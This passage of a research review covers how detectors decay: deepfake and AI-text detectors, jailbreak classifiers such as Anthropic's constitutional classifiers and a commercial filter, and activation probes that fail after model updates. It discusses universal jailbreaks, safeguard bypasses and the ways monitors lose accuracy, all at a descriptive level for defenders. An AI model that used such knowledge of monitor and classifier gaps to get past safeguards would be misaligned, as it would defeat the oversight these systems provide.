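| Range on 2024 material | 0.50–0.63 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Relative fall, from these means | 41% | 48% | 45% |
| Fall stated in the paper | 50% | 48% | 45% |

The falls the paper states for audio and images are percentages of the original AUC. The 50% fall it states for video does not match its own scores, which give 41%, and no single video detector lost more than 46%. A percentage fall in AUC understates the decline because guessing already scores 0.5. The video detectors lost 89% of their advantage over guessing, the image detectors 92% and the audio detectors 97%.

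Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, on images alone, in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*. They tested 16 detection methods, some in several versions, on balanced samples from 12 collections that together hold 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method averaged 75.0% accuracy according to the paper's text, or 78.0% according to its results table. The worst averaged 37.5%. Average accuracy fell from about 79% on generators from 2020 and 2021 to about 38% on those from 2024.

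Images from commercial generators and recent open models were the hardest to detect. Average accuracy was 18–30% on images from Flux Dev, Firefly v4 and Midjourney v7, so the detectors labelled most of them as real. Results varied widely between detectors, however, and a few remained almost perfect on many recent generators. Ren and colleagues kept every detector's threshold at 0.5. Some detectors had an AUC above 0.8 but an accuracy below 50% on the same collection, so they could still rank the images well, as the art detector could. The accuracy figures are for detectors used as downloaded, and a new threshold would improve some of them.

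In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a video test from clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They began with 271 real clips and had an AI model describe each one. They then used seven generators, released between July 2025 and March 2026, to produce 2,420 fakes from the descriptions or, for some fakes, from the first frame of the real clip. All clips last five seconds, have the same resolution and contain no sound or overlaid text.

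Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces, were tested on the newer clips in DF26. GenD-PE did best, with an AUC of 0.697, down from 0.899 on an earlier benchmark, CelebDF++. The detector that had led on CelebDF++ fell from 0.943 to 0.498. Some detectors did worse than guessing on particular generators. Effort had an AUC of 0.136 on clips from Grok Imagine, so when comparing a real clip with a fake one, it rated the real one as more suspicious about 86% of the time, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

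People also did poorly. The headline figure of 52.6% is the share of fakes that viewers recognized. They judged 76.0% of the real clips correctly, so their accuracy on an even mix would be about 64%. Since they called about 24% of the real clips fake, they would have called about the same share of the fakes fake if they could see no difference. They came close to this with one generator, LTX 2.3 working from a first frame, recognizing 25.2% of its fakes. Yet several detectors did relatively well on that generator's clips, with AUCs of about 0.8. Human reviewers and detectors therefore fail on different fakes, which is a reason to use both. The viewers were mostly students at technical universities, and trained reviewers may do better.

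### Training data and design

Ren and colleagues conclude that a detector's training data matters more than its design. Their best evidence comes from AIDE, a detector with three versions that use the same network but were trained on different images. All three scored at least 98% on GenImage, a widely used collection of images from mostly older generators. On a more varied collection covering 46 generators, their scores were about 50 points apart. The version trained on images from ProGAN, a 2017 GAN, scored close to 100% on ProGAN and a related generator and close to zero on everything else. The network could have learned other generators' fingerprints, but it didn't need them to classify its training images.

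For DRCT, a second family of detectors in the same study, the network by contrast mattered more than the training set on one collection of diffusion images. DRCT's four versions combine two networks with two training sets, one from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and one from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Switching the training set changed accuracy by 1.5 to 3.4 points, while switching the network changed it by 27 to 29. The training set probably made little difference because the two versions of Stable Diffusion are closely related, so detectors learn much the same traces from either set. Design also made a clear difference when Pellegrini and colleagues trained every detector on the same images. Average AUC on upcoming generators was 0.82 for the smallest network they fully retrained and 0.94 for the best.

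Training data seems to matter most when its generators differ greatly from those the detector will face. Someone choosing a detector should therefore look first at which generators it was trained on, and then at its design. High scores on familiar data don't help much with this choice. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), the text classifiers that scored best on their own dataset had overfitted to its quirks, while simpler linear classifiers generalized more consistently to new material.

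General-purpose language models offer another way to keep up with new generators, at least for text. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models from three generations write 1,000 texts each, then had every model judge all 15,000 texts and 1,000 more by humans. As detectors, the models from 2023 and early 2024 had an average F1 of 0.23, while those from 2026 averaged 0.93. Text from the 2026 models was harder to detect, but the choice of detector affected F1 far more. Average F1 ranged from 0.74 on text by Llama 3.3, the easiest to detect, to 0.64 on text by Claude Opus 4.7, the hardest.

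An operator who relies on a prompted model could therefore update the detector by switching to a newer model, without collecting any examples. But the result may somewhat overstate the newest models' accuracy. The human texts come from a public dataset that those models could have seen in training, which would make the texts easier to recognize as human.

### New generators or different material?

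A drop in detector performance between two datasets can reflect other differences besides new generators. The 2024 media that Chandra and colleagues collected had newer fakes than the older benchmarks, but it also had more languages, more editing and more hard cases, since people tend to submit items they can't judge themselves. Comparing CelebDF++ with DF26 raises a similar problem, because CelebDF++ contains swapped and animated faces while DF26 contains wholly generated scenes. Other comparisons from these studies hold more conditions fixed.

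| Study and detector | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Synthetic Media Shift*, B-Free | Images from early 2023 or late 2025 | Platform, balance of real and fake | Caught 70.7%, then 41.7% |
| Shykula and colleagues, PwTF-DVD | Wan 2.2 or HunyuanVideo 1.5 | Real clips, descriptions, length, resolution | AUC 0.93 and 0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues, Pangram 4 | Ordinary prose or proofs | Language models, file format | Caught 79.7% and 36.3% |
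| Chandra and colleagues, retrained audio detectors | Background music | Detectors, year of collection | False negative rate 26% higher with music |

The first two rows show that a change of generator can greatly weaken a detector by itself. The video comparison is better controlled because both generators worked from the same written descriptions, but they came out only four months apart, so it provides little evidence about the effect of age. The images from X cover almost three years, and the researchers matched real and fake images by year. The false alarm rate stayed steady, which is evidence against a general change in the pictures people post. But heavier compression or editing could hide traces in the fakes without making real photographs look suspicious, so new generators may not explain all of the decline.

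The last two rows show that the material can matter just as much. Pangram 4, a commercial text detector, missed most of the proofs but caught most of the prose by the same language models. Its maker says it catches more than 99% of AI text, but the evaluation behind that figure left out mathematical prompts. Music is a particular problem because people who make deepfakes often add it. Chandra and colleagues also found that accuracy was 9% lower on images with overlaid text and 31% lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake.

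When a detector's catch rate falls, the operator should break the sample down before attributing the drop to a new generator. Applying the same compression and editing to the new generator's output and to a set of older fakes would show how much of the drop comes from the generator. If the detector also misses the processed older fakes, the operator needs more varied training material, and adding unprocessed images from the new generator may not help.

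### What retraining recovers, and how much data it takes

The easiest repair is to reset the detector's threshold, which requires human-written material of the right kind but no examples from the new generator. When Huang and colleagues reset Pangram 4's threshold to flag 0.1% of human-written passages, its catch rate on proofs copied from PDF files rose from 32.4% to 65.6%. The new threshold also produces more false alarms than the maker's own setting, for which the maker reports a rate of 0.004%. The 0.1% rate is a rough estimate, because it corresponds to just three of the 3,000 human passages the researchers had for this step.

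Chandra and colleagues retrained their nine detectors on 60% of the 2024 material, which came to about 27 hours of video, 34 hours of audio and 1,200 images. They tested the detectors on the rest.

| | Best AUC before retraining | Best AUC after retraining | Top commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The image detectors gained only 4.5% on average, which the researchers attribute to having too few images. The best commercial image detector had an AUC of 0.90, so better detection was possible. The audio scores are probably too high, because the team consulted commercial audio detectors when labelling some clips. All the material dates from one year, so the gains show recovery only on fakes like those in the training set, not on newer ones.

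Retraining on a small amount of data can improve a detector even on generators missing from that data, but the result depends on which generator made the training fakes. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on 71 real clips of official statements and the fakes that a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, had made from their first frames. On clips of other kinds, its average AUC over all seven generators rose from 0.76 to 0.82. It improved from 0.67 to 0.97 on Grok Imagine and from 0.77 to 0.96 on Veo 3.1, neither of which was in the training data, but fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Training on fakes from Wan 2.2 instead left the average almost unchanged, and training on fakes from LTX 2.3 lowered it to 0.72. An operator with a small budget should try training on several generators separately and keep the version of the detector that does best on generators it wasn't trained on.

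Between these extremes, Pellegrini and colleagues used 4,000 images per generator, which was enough for their detectors to recover even after Stable Diffusion arrived. Computing time is a minor obstacle at this scale, since their most demanding detector went through all 36 generators in sequence in about a day on one graphics card. Getting the images is harder, because nobody can collect a new generator's output until it is available, and some companies' terms forbid training other models on that output. The commercial clips in DF26, for example, are for evaluation only.

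More training data does not always solve the problem. Adding GPT-5 text to the training set helped the detector in *Relational Over-Regularization* but did not fully close the gap, probably because its method depends on a trait that GPT-5 lacks. Retraining can also increase false alarms, as it did for the image detector LTD. Tests of retrained detectors should therefore include plenty of recent real material as well as fakes.

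An operator can estimate the next drop in a detector's catch rate by leaving the newest generator out of training and then testing the detector on it. Leaving out a language model lowered the catch rate of Huang and colleagues' detectors by 4 to 11 points. That is a reasonable allowance for an ordinary release when the training set already contains many similar models, but it would be far too small for a change of method like the one from GANs to diffusion.

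## Jailbreak classifiers and new attacks

People design jailbreaks to get past safeguards, whereas new image generators get past detectors mostly by accident. They keep rewriting a jailbreak until it works, then often share it. But the attacks appear in the chatbot operator's own traffic, where the operator can find them and retrain the classifier on them. How stale a jailbreak classifier gets therefore depends on how quickly the operator responds as well as how quickly attackers develop new attacks.

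### Where the classifier sits

An input classifier checks each request before the model processes it, and an output classifier checks the model's answer before the user sees it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output classifier that updates its score with every token (a word or part of a word) and stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. Users wait while these checks run, so the classifiers have to be fast and are therefore usually small.

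Small classifiers are also quick to retrain. Piet and colleagues point out that retraining a leading chatbot model is so slow and expensive that its built-in safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. The commercial filter in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* takes about six hours to train on eight graphics processors, and its operator can replace it without changing the model it protects.

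Changes to the product can also make a classifier stale. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for AI agents at Uber. Such agents often gain new tools and data sources, and each addition can change which requests are legitimate. Operators should therefore re-certify the classifier when an agent gains a new tool, even if attackers have done nothing new.

The test has to cover the whole system, not just the classifier. In Sharma and colleagues' testing, the classifier correctly flagged the answers one tester received, but a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag. As a result, the tester seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question.

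### Nine months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 attacks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from the logs of a public chatbot. About 3,000 of the attacks were simulated using 76 jailbreak texts from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten texts a day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and combined each with a different harmful request. Most of the other attacks came from an existing collection, which the researchers checked by hand. Only about a third of the 2,674 distinct texts it listed as jailbreaks met their definition.

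The rise in false negatives from 0.2% to 5.5% mentioned earlier is for a detector trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged. The 5.5% figure is at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The researchers then retrained the detector on its own labels. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new requests, added those labels to the training data without correcting them, and trained a new detector on everything collected so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the average false negative rate over the nine months from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining each week on correct human labels also gave 0.3%, so for this dataset, human labels after the first month did not reduce the rate further. On the last month of data, monthly retraining worked as well as weekly retraining.

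The frequency mattered much more when the detector started with only one week of human-labelled data. The table shows false negative rates for that case.

| Labels used in retraining | False positive rate | Never retrained | Weekly | Monthly | Every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Human | 0.3% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Detector's own | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
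| Human | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Even retraining every two months was nearly enough when the detector learned from human labels. Retraining it on its own labels helped little or not at all unless the researchers did so weekly, and at the 1% setting it did worse than a detector they never retrained. Piet and colleagues ran these tests only once, so the smaller differences may be noise, but the gap between human labels and the detector's own is too large and consistent to dismiss.

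### Why self-labelling works, and when it stops

Suppose a detector flags requests that score above 0.5, and attacks from the month it was trained typically score 0.95. If the detector stays the same while attacks change enough to lower their typical score by 0.1 each month, a typical attack will score 0.45 after five months and won't be flagged.

With monthly retraining, attacks have only one month to change before the detector is updated. The typical new attack scores 0.85, so the detector correctly labels it as harmful. Retraining on that label raises the score for similar attacks back to about 0.95, and the next month's decline starts from there. The method works as long as changes in the attacks lower their score between updates by less than the gap between their usual score and the threshold. A detector trained on too little data starts with a smaller gap and makes more labelling errors,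 which explains the poor results after one week of human labels.

A completely new kind of attack might score 0.1 on its first day, so the detector labels it harmless, and that wrong label goes into the training data. The next version then learns that such requests are safe, and retraining more often would only make it learn this sooner.

Piet and colleagues tested the first part of this process with two kinds of machine-generated attack that were missing from their data. Among prompts that drew a harmful answer from the model, the self-trained detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. The researchers did not retrain the detector on those mistakes, so the further decline is a prediction.

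To find new attacks, the researchers built a second system, active monitoring, which tests an attack's effect instead of its wording. When the model gives a harmful answer, the system checks whether the same jailbreak text also gets a small model to answer other harmful requests. It caught 51% and 79% of the same two sets of prompts. It was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar attacks, missing 4.1% of the attacks in the main dataset that had produced harmful answers, at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers suggest using it mainly to alert human analysts, who could add confirmed examples to the training data.

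Retraining on only the uncertain cases worked poorly. When the researchers kept just the half of the new data that the detector was least sure about, its false negative rate was 2.2%, compared with 0.2% when they used all the new data and 2.0% with no retraining. Kan and colleagues got much better results from uncertain cases with malware, but they used correct labels rather than a detector's own, which are most likely to be wrong where the detector is uncertain.

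Self-labelling could also fail in ordinary traffic because attacks are much rarer there. About one request in six in this dataset is an attack, so at a false positive rate of 0.1% nearly all of the detector's "harmful" labels are correct. If only 10 of 100,000 requests were attacks, the detector would catch about 10 and wrongly flag about 100 harmless ones, so around nine in ten of its "harmful" labels would be wrong. An operator with such traffic needs people to check at least the flagged requests before retraining on them.

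The study has other limits. Its data are three years old, and most of its attacks are variations on 76 texts. It covers only single-message attacks, while real attackers can spread an attempt over a conversation. It also assumes that attackers do not know about the detector or adapt to it. If the data are spread evenly over the months, the last month has about 2,000 harmless requests, so a 0.1% false positive rate corresponds to only two of them. An operator facing determined attackers should expect faster decay than Piet and colleagues measured, and should allow for that when using their figures to set a re-certification interval.

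### A filter updated within a day

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, published in August 2026, describes a faster way to update a classifier, in which people confirm each new threat before retraining starts. Some of its authors work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells the filter. The study follows six rounds of updates between April and June 2026, each prompted by a threat that had got past the version in use.

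In each round, Sangfor's security team spends about two hours confirming the threat and collecting at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in roughly five hours. Checking and selecting these takes another three hours and training takes six, for a total of 16 hours. Two of the six rounds needed an extra training stage, which raised their total to 24 hours. Previously, Sangfor's staff needed 40 to 90 hours per threat and could handle at most three or four threats a month.

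Over the two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the examples are weak. Staff took over after the system failed twice.

Customers are exposed for longer than these times suggest. The times are measured from when staff take up a threat, after it has already got through, and they exclude the release review that the new version still has to pass. An auditor should ask for the time from the first missed attack to the release of the repaired filter.

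The updates seem to have worked well. Three of the six threats were new disguises for familiar requests, and three were categories of harm the filter had never learned. The original version's F1 on all six ranged from 0.22 to 0.84, while the final version's ranged from 0.96 to 0.99. Most of the test material came from Sangfor's own traffic, but the final version also scored 0.92 to 0.97 on attacks the researchers reproduced from published work. They have released all the test sets. On six public benchmarks, the original scored 0.77 to 0.94 and the final version 0.77 to 0.95, so someone relying on those benchmarks would hardly have noticed the improvement.

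A new threat can also cause false alarms. On requests framed as role-play, the original filter caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. On requests for help with gambling, it caught only 43% of the harmful ones. After updates for these two threats, it caught at least 97% of the harmful requests and flagged less than 2% of the harmless ones in each case.

The system releases a new version only if its F1 score is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. Operators could use a similar rule for re-certification. They could set separate limits for false negatives and false positives, since an F1 score can hide a change in either.

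### The novelty score

Sangfor's staff learn of new disguises from customers, their own attack exercises, research papers and security forums. New categories of harm are harder to spot because the requests look ordinary. Customers report most of these categories, and the company also uses a novelty score to search for unreported ones.

A language model first converts each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system finds the ten training examples whose embeddings are most similar to it and calculates

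novelty = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over those ten examples.

Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If a request's similarities to its ten nearest examples average 0.7, its novelty is 0.3.

To set the threshold, the system scores every training example against the others and takes the score that only 1% of them exceed. It groups live requests that score above the threshold by topic and sends a group to the security team once it reaches 30 requests. The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what people ask about, or noise. The system recalculates the threshold after each update, so a category stops looking new once the filter has learned it.

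The human decision is essential because the score measures unfamiliarity, not harm. Requiring a person to approve each threat also makes it hard for attackers to corrupt the training data with wrong labels. But the score will probably miss a harmful request that closely resembles harmless training examples, and a rare threat may take a long time to produce 30 similar requests. An operator worried about rare but catastrophic misuse would need a minimum much lower than 30.

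### What Anthropic changed between generations

Anthropic trains its "constitutional classifiers" on examples that language models write from a list of rules about what to allow and what to block. When a new threat appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training data. Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in January 2025, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checked the request and another checked the answer. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But the system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing.

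The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful questions in a field. Testers attacked an early version for an estimated 3,000 hours or more and found none, but participants in a later public contest found one.

Further testing revealed two broad types of attack that the first-generation classifiers handled badly. Both exploited the fact that these classifiers judged the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes three successive replacements. The first was a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. The second added a classifier that uses less compute to screen all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the stronger one. The third uses an activation probe for the initial screening.

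The researchers compared the systems by paying people to attack them and counting the serious jailbreaks. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
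| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because there were few serious jailbreaks to count. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the payments partway through. All three newer systems had lower rates than the first, so some improvement is likely, but its size is uncertain.

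The drop in false alarms also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% for the newest system. Compared with the rebuilt version of the older system in the table, the drop is about 32%.

The result also depends on the attacker. Paid testers attacked the two-stage system without the probe, and none found a jailbreak that made it answer all eight questions in similar detail to an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

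### Decay or an old gap

The weaknesses in Anthropic's first-generation classifiers were there from the start. An unchanged classifier always gives the same text the same score, so any attack that gets past it today would have done so on the day it was certified. Its miss rate changes when the mix of inputs changes. If newer versions of known attacks gradually move away from the training examples, the miss rate rises, and an operator can measure how fast. The measured miss rate may also jump when somebody discovers a kind of attack that the classifier never could catch, but this shows that the original test was too narrow and is little help in estimating the speed of decay.

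Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Three days is hardly enough time for gradual drift, so the gap must have existed at release. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that a retrained classifier now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it isn't the classifier's overall catch rate.

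An operator should also record misses by seriousness, separating those that expose only borderline material, those that unlock one harmful task, and those that unlock a whole field. Otherwise a rise in trivial misses could look the same as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic, for example, makes its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the Amazon technique unlocked only routine defensive work within that margin, and that weaker models could do the same. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, though government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

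An operator can tell decay from an old gap by saving each certified version of the classifier, along with dated examples of the attacks it faced. If the current version catches last year's examples of a known attack but misses this year's variations, it is decaying. If the current and saved versions all miss a new kind of attack, the gap is old. The operator should add that attack to the test set, but that evidence alone is not a reason to re-certify more often. If an earlier version catches an attack that the current one misses, an update caused the problem, and the operator may want to restore the earlier version while fixing the current one.

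Testing more often on familiar attacks won't find old gaps. Finding them takes people who are trying to break the system, and the results depend on how much effort they put in. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute bypassed every system it tested, but that the time it needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. The research organisation FAR.AI measured the cost of attacking four models, testing each in the same way, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but a reliable jailbreak cost less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

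A certificate should therefore state how many hours or dollars the testers spent, and how skilled they were. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the universal jailbreaks for the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, and the only one for the combined classifier took 100 hours. Both systems could easily have passed a re-test that gave each attacker 20 hours.

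## Classifiers that read a model's internal activations

An activation probe takes the guarded model's internal activations as input, so updating that model can change the probe's scores even if users and attackers keep sending the same requests.

### What a probe reads

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has a fixed length (4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B), so it represents a point in a space with that many dimensions. Taking the last token's activations, or averaging over several tokens, gives a single list that serves as the prompt's embedding.

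A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *x*s are the activations, the *w*s are the weights and *b* is a constant. The weights come from training on labelled prompts, and together they define a direction in the space. Prompts that lie further along this direction get higher scores, while movement at right angles to it makes no difference.

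Probes are attractive because they reuse activations that the guarded model already computes. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, while adding almost no computation.

### How an update can break a probe

Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. Harmless prompts form a cloud centred on (0, 0), and harmful prompts form another centred on (4, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe uses the first number as its score, with a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless prompts. An update then rotates all the points around (0, 0). The clouds are as far apart as before, but part of the distance between them now lies along the second number, which the probe ignores.

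| Rotation | Average score of harmful prompts | AUC | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 30° | 3.5 | 0.993 | 87% |
| 60° | 2.0 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 90° | 0.0 | 0.50 | 1% |

A new probe trained after the 90-degree rotation would do as well as the original, since the model still separates the two kinds of prompt. An update can also shift all the points by the same amount. If every score rose by 1, the AUC would not change, but the probe would flag 9% of harmless prompts.

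Fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new examples) can cause such movements because it adjusts the model only to improve its outputs. Later layers can adapt to changes in earlier ones, but the probe is not retrained and keeps its old weights.

Rotations in real models can be large without harming a probe much. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a reasoning model trained on the reasoning of a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the change in AUC ranged only from −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation available to a newly trained probe, while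 the simple geometry above predicts 82–86%. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probes ignore. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC, so measuring the angle cannot replace testing the probe.

### Twelve kinds of update

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the broadest test of routine updates. It covers two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and four kinds of probe. One detects harmful requests, one detects personal data, one recognizes high-stakes situations in artificial examples, and one separates unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, to help decide whether the model should refuse.

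Five of the twelve updates only compressed the model by storing its numbers less precisely. The other seven fine-tuned it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. For six of these, Duan trained adapters for general instructions, safety and the removal of personal data, and tested each one both attached to the model and merged into its weights. For the seventh, Duan trained a safety adapter on a compressed model.

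For every combination, Duan read six layers and trained five versions of the probe, which gave 2,520 test cells, excluding compressed versions that were unavailable for Gemma. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 before the update. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe whose AUC ended below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Unusable |
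|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Adapter attached | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| Adapter on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells. The cells come from only 21 updated models, and the fine-tuned ones used only eight separately trained adapters, so many cells succeed or fail together. Still, the gap between compression and fine-tuning appeared in both models and is much too wide to depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop.

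The type of probe mattered nearly as much as the type of update.

| Probe | Median AUC before update | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.85 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.95 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.99 | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates include the compressed models, which had almost no big drops. For the fine-tuned models alone, the published totals imply big drops in 82–86% of cells for personal data and 8–12% for refusal. The personal-data probes started closest to the 0.70 line, and two of the seven fine-tuning updates had trained the model to handle personal data differently. Duan also suggests that small details of a text, such as whether it contains a phone number, may be easier to displace than broad features such as harmfulness.

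The refusal probes may be less robust than they look here. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals and tested probes trained on the same prompts Duan used. Ordinary probes lost about 5 to 10 points of AUC out of 100. Compression alone lowered AUC by 2 to 4 points on the smaller model, but had almost no effect on the larger one. An operator should not exempt a type of probe or update from re-certification just because it did well in one study.

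### Failures that AUC misses

Duan's criteria depend entirely on AUC. In the 18 cases that Shire and Kim studied, AUC barely changed, so by those criteria none of the probes was stale. But with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the actual rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one.

In the most worrying case, the developer replaced version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct with version 0.2, and the probe's catch rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Its AUC barely changed (0.978 to 0.973). False alarms also nearly disappeared, so complaints from blocked users would not have revealed the problem.

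The purpose of a model update can affect a probe's false positive rate more than the update's length, and even a brief safety update can raise that rate sharply. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model on either general instructions or safety examples and measured the false positive rate at each layer. After 25 training steps, the rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target for general instructions and 21 times for safety examples. After 100 steps, it was 1.4 times and 10 times. They suspect that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side of the probe that signals harm. They trained each version only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

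### Mapping new activations to old ones

The obvious repair is to train a new probe on the updated model. Duan did this in 42 cells and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which confirms that the models had usually kept the relevant information. Retraining requires labelled prompts, so Duan also tried a repair that does not need them.

The operator first runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and records both sets of activations. The next step is to fit a matrix *A* so that

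*A* × new activation ≈ old activation.

From then on, the system multiplies every new activation by *A* before passing it to the old probe. In the two-dimensional example, a 90-degree rotation moves the centre of the harmful prompts from (4, 0) to (0, 4). The fitted matrix moves it back to (4, 0), and the probe again gives it a score of 4. Nobody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless to fit the matrix, because each prompt's old activation is the target for its new one. The operator does need the old model or a saved record of its activations, and should save that record before retiring the model.

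Duan tested this on 216 cells, and the map repaired all 111 that needed it. The standard for repair was lenient. A probe had to regain half of its lost AUC or get back above 0.70, so one that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would have passed at 0.71. Typically, personal-data probes returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 (0.855 before the updates), and probes for harmful requests returned to at least 0.954 (0.951 before). Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse.

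A successful map does not guarantee that the old threshold still works. Shire and Kim fitted maps in two ways because Duan does not specify a method. The false positive rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with ridge regression, and in 13 of 27 with a method that allows only rotations and reflections. Few of those probes had lost much AUC before mapping, so the map had little to repair and the main problem was the threshold.

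Resetting the threshold worked much better. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold that flagged 1% of them. In nine cases, this brought the average false positive rate on other prompts to within 2% of the target. But the new threshold did not always restore the catch rate. For one updated Mistral model, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. The operator therefore also needs labelled harmful prompts to measure the catch rate after an update.

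These prompts should resemble the ones the probe will be used on. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection, but it caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in another, even though the base model had not changed. Like a text classifier, a probe can fail because its inputs have changed, and matching new activations to old ones does not fix that kind of failure.

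### Predicting which probes will fail

A company that serves many fine-tuned versions of a model may have hundreds of combinations of probe and update to check. Duan trained standard machine-learning methods to predict how much an update would lower a probe's AUC, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the probe's subject, layer and original performance, and measurements of how the old model separated the two classes.

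To test whether the predictions would work in new situations, Duan left out one type of update, one probe subject or one model at a time. The table shows how well each method ranked the left-out cells, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The comparison method predicts the average fall seen in similar past cases.

| Left out of training | Past averages | Trained predictor |
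|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| One family of updates | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| One probe subject | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| One model | 0.64 | 0.67 |

An operator who can check only 30% of the cells would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops with the predictor than with the alternatives Duan tried.

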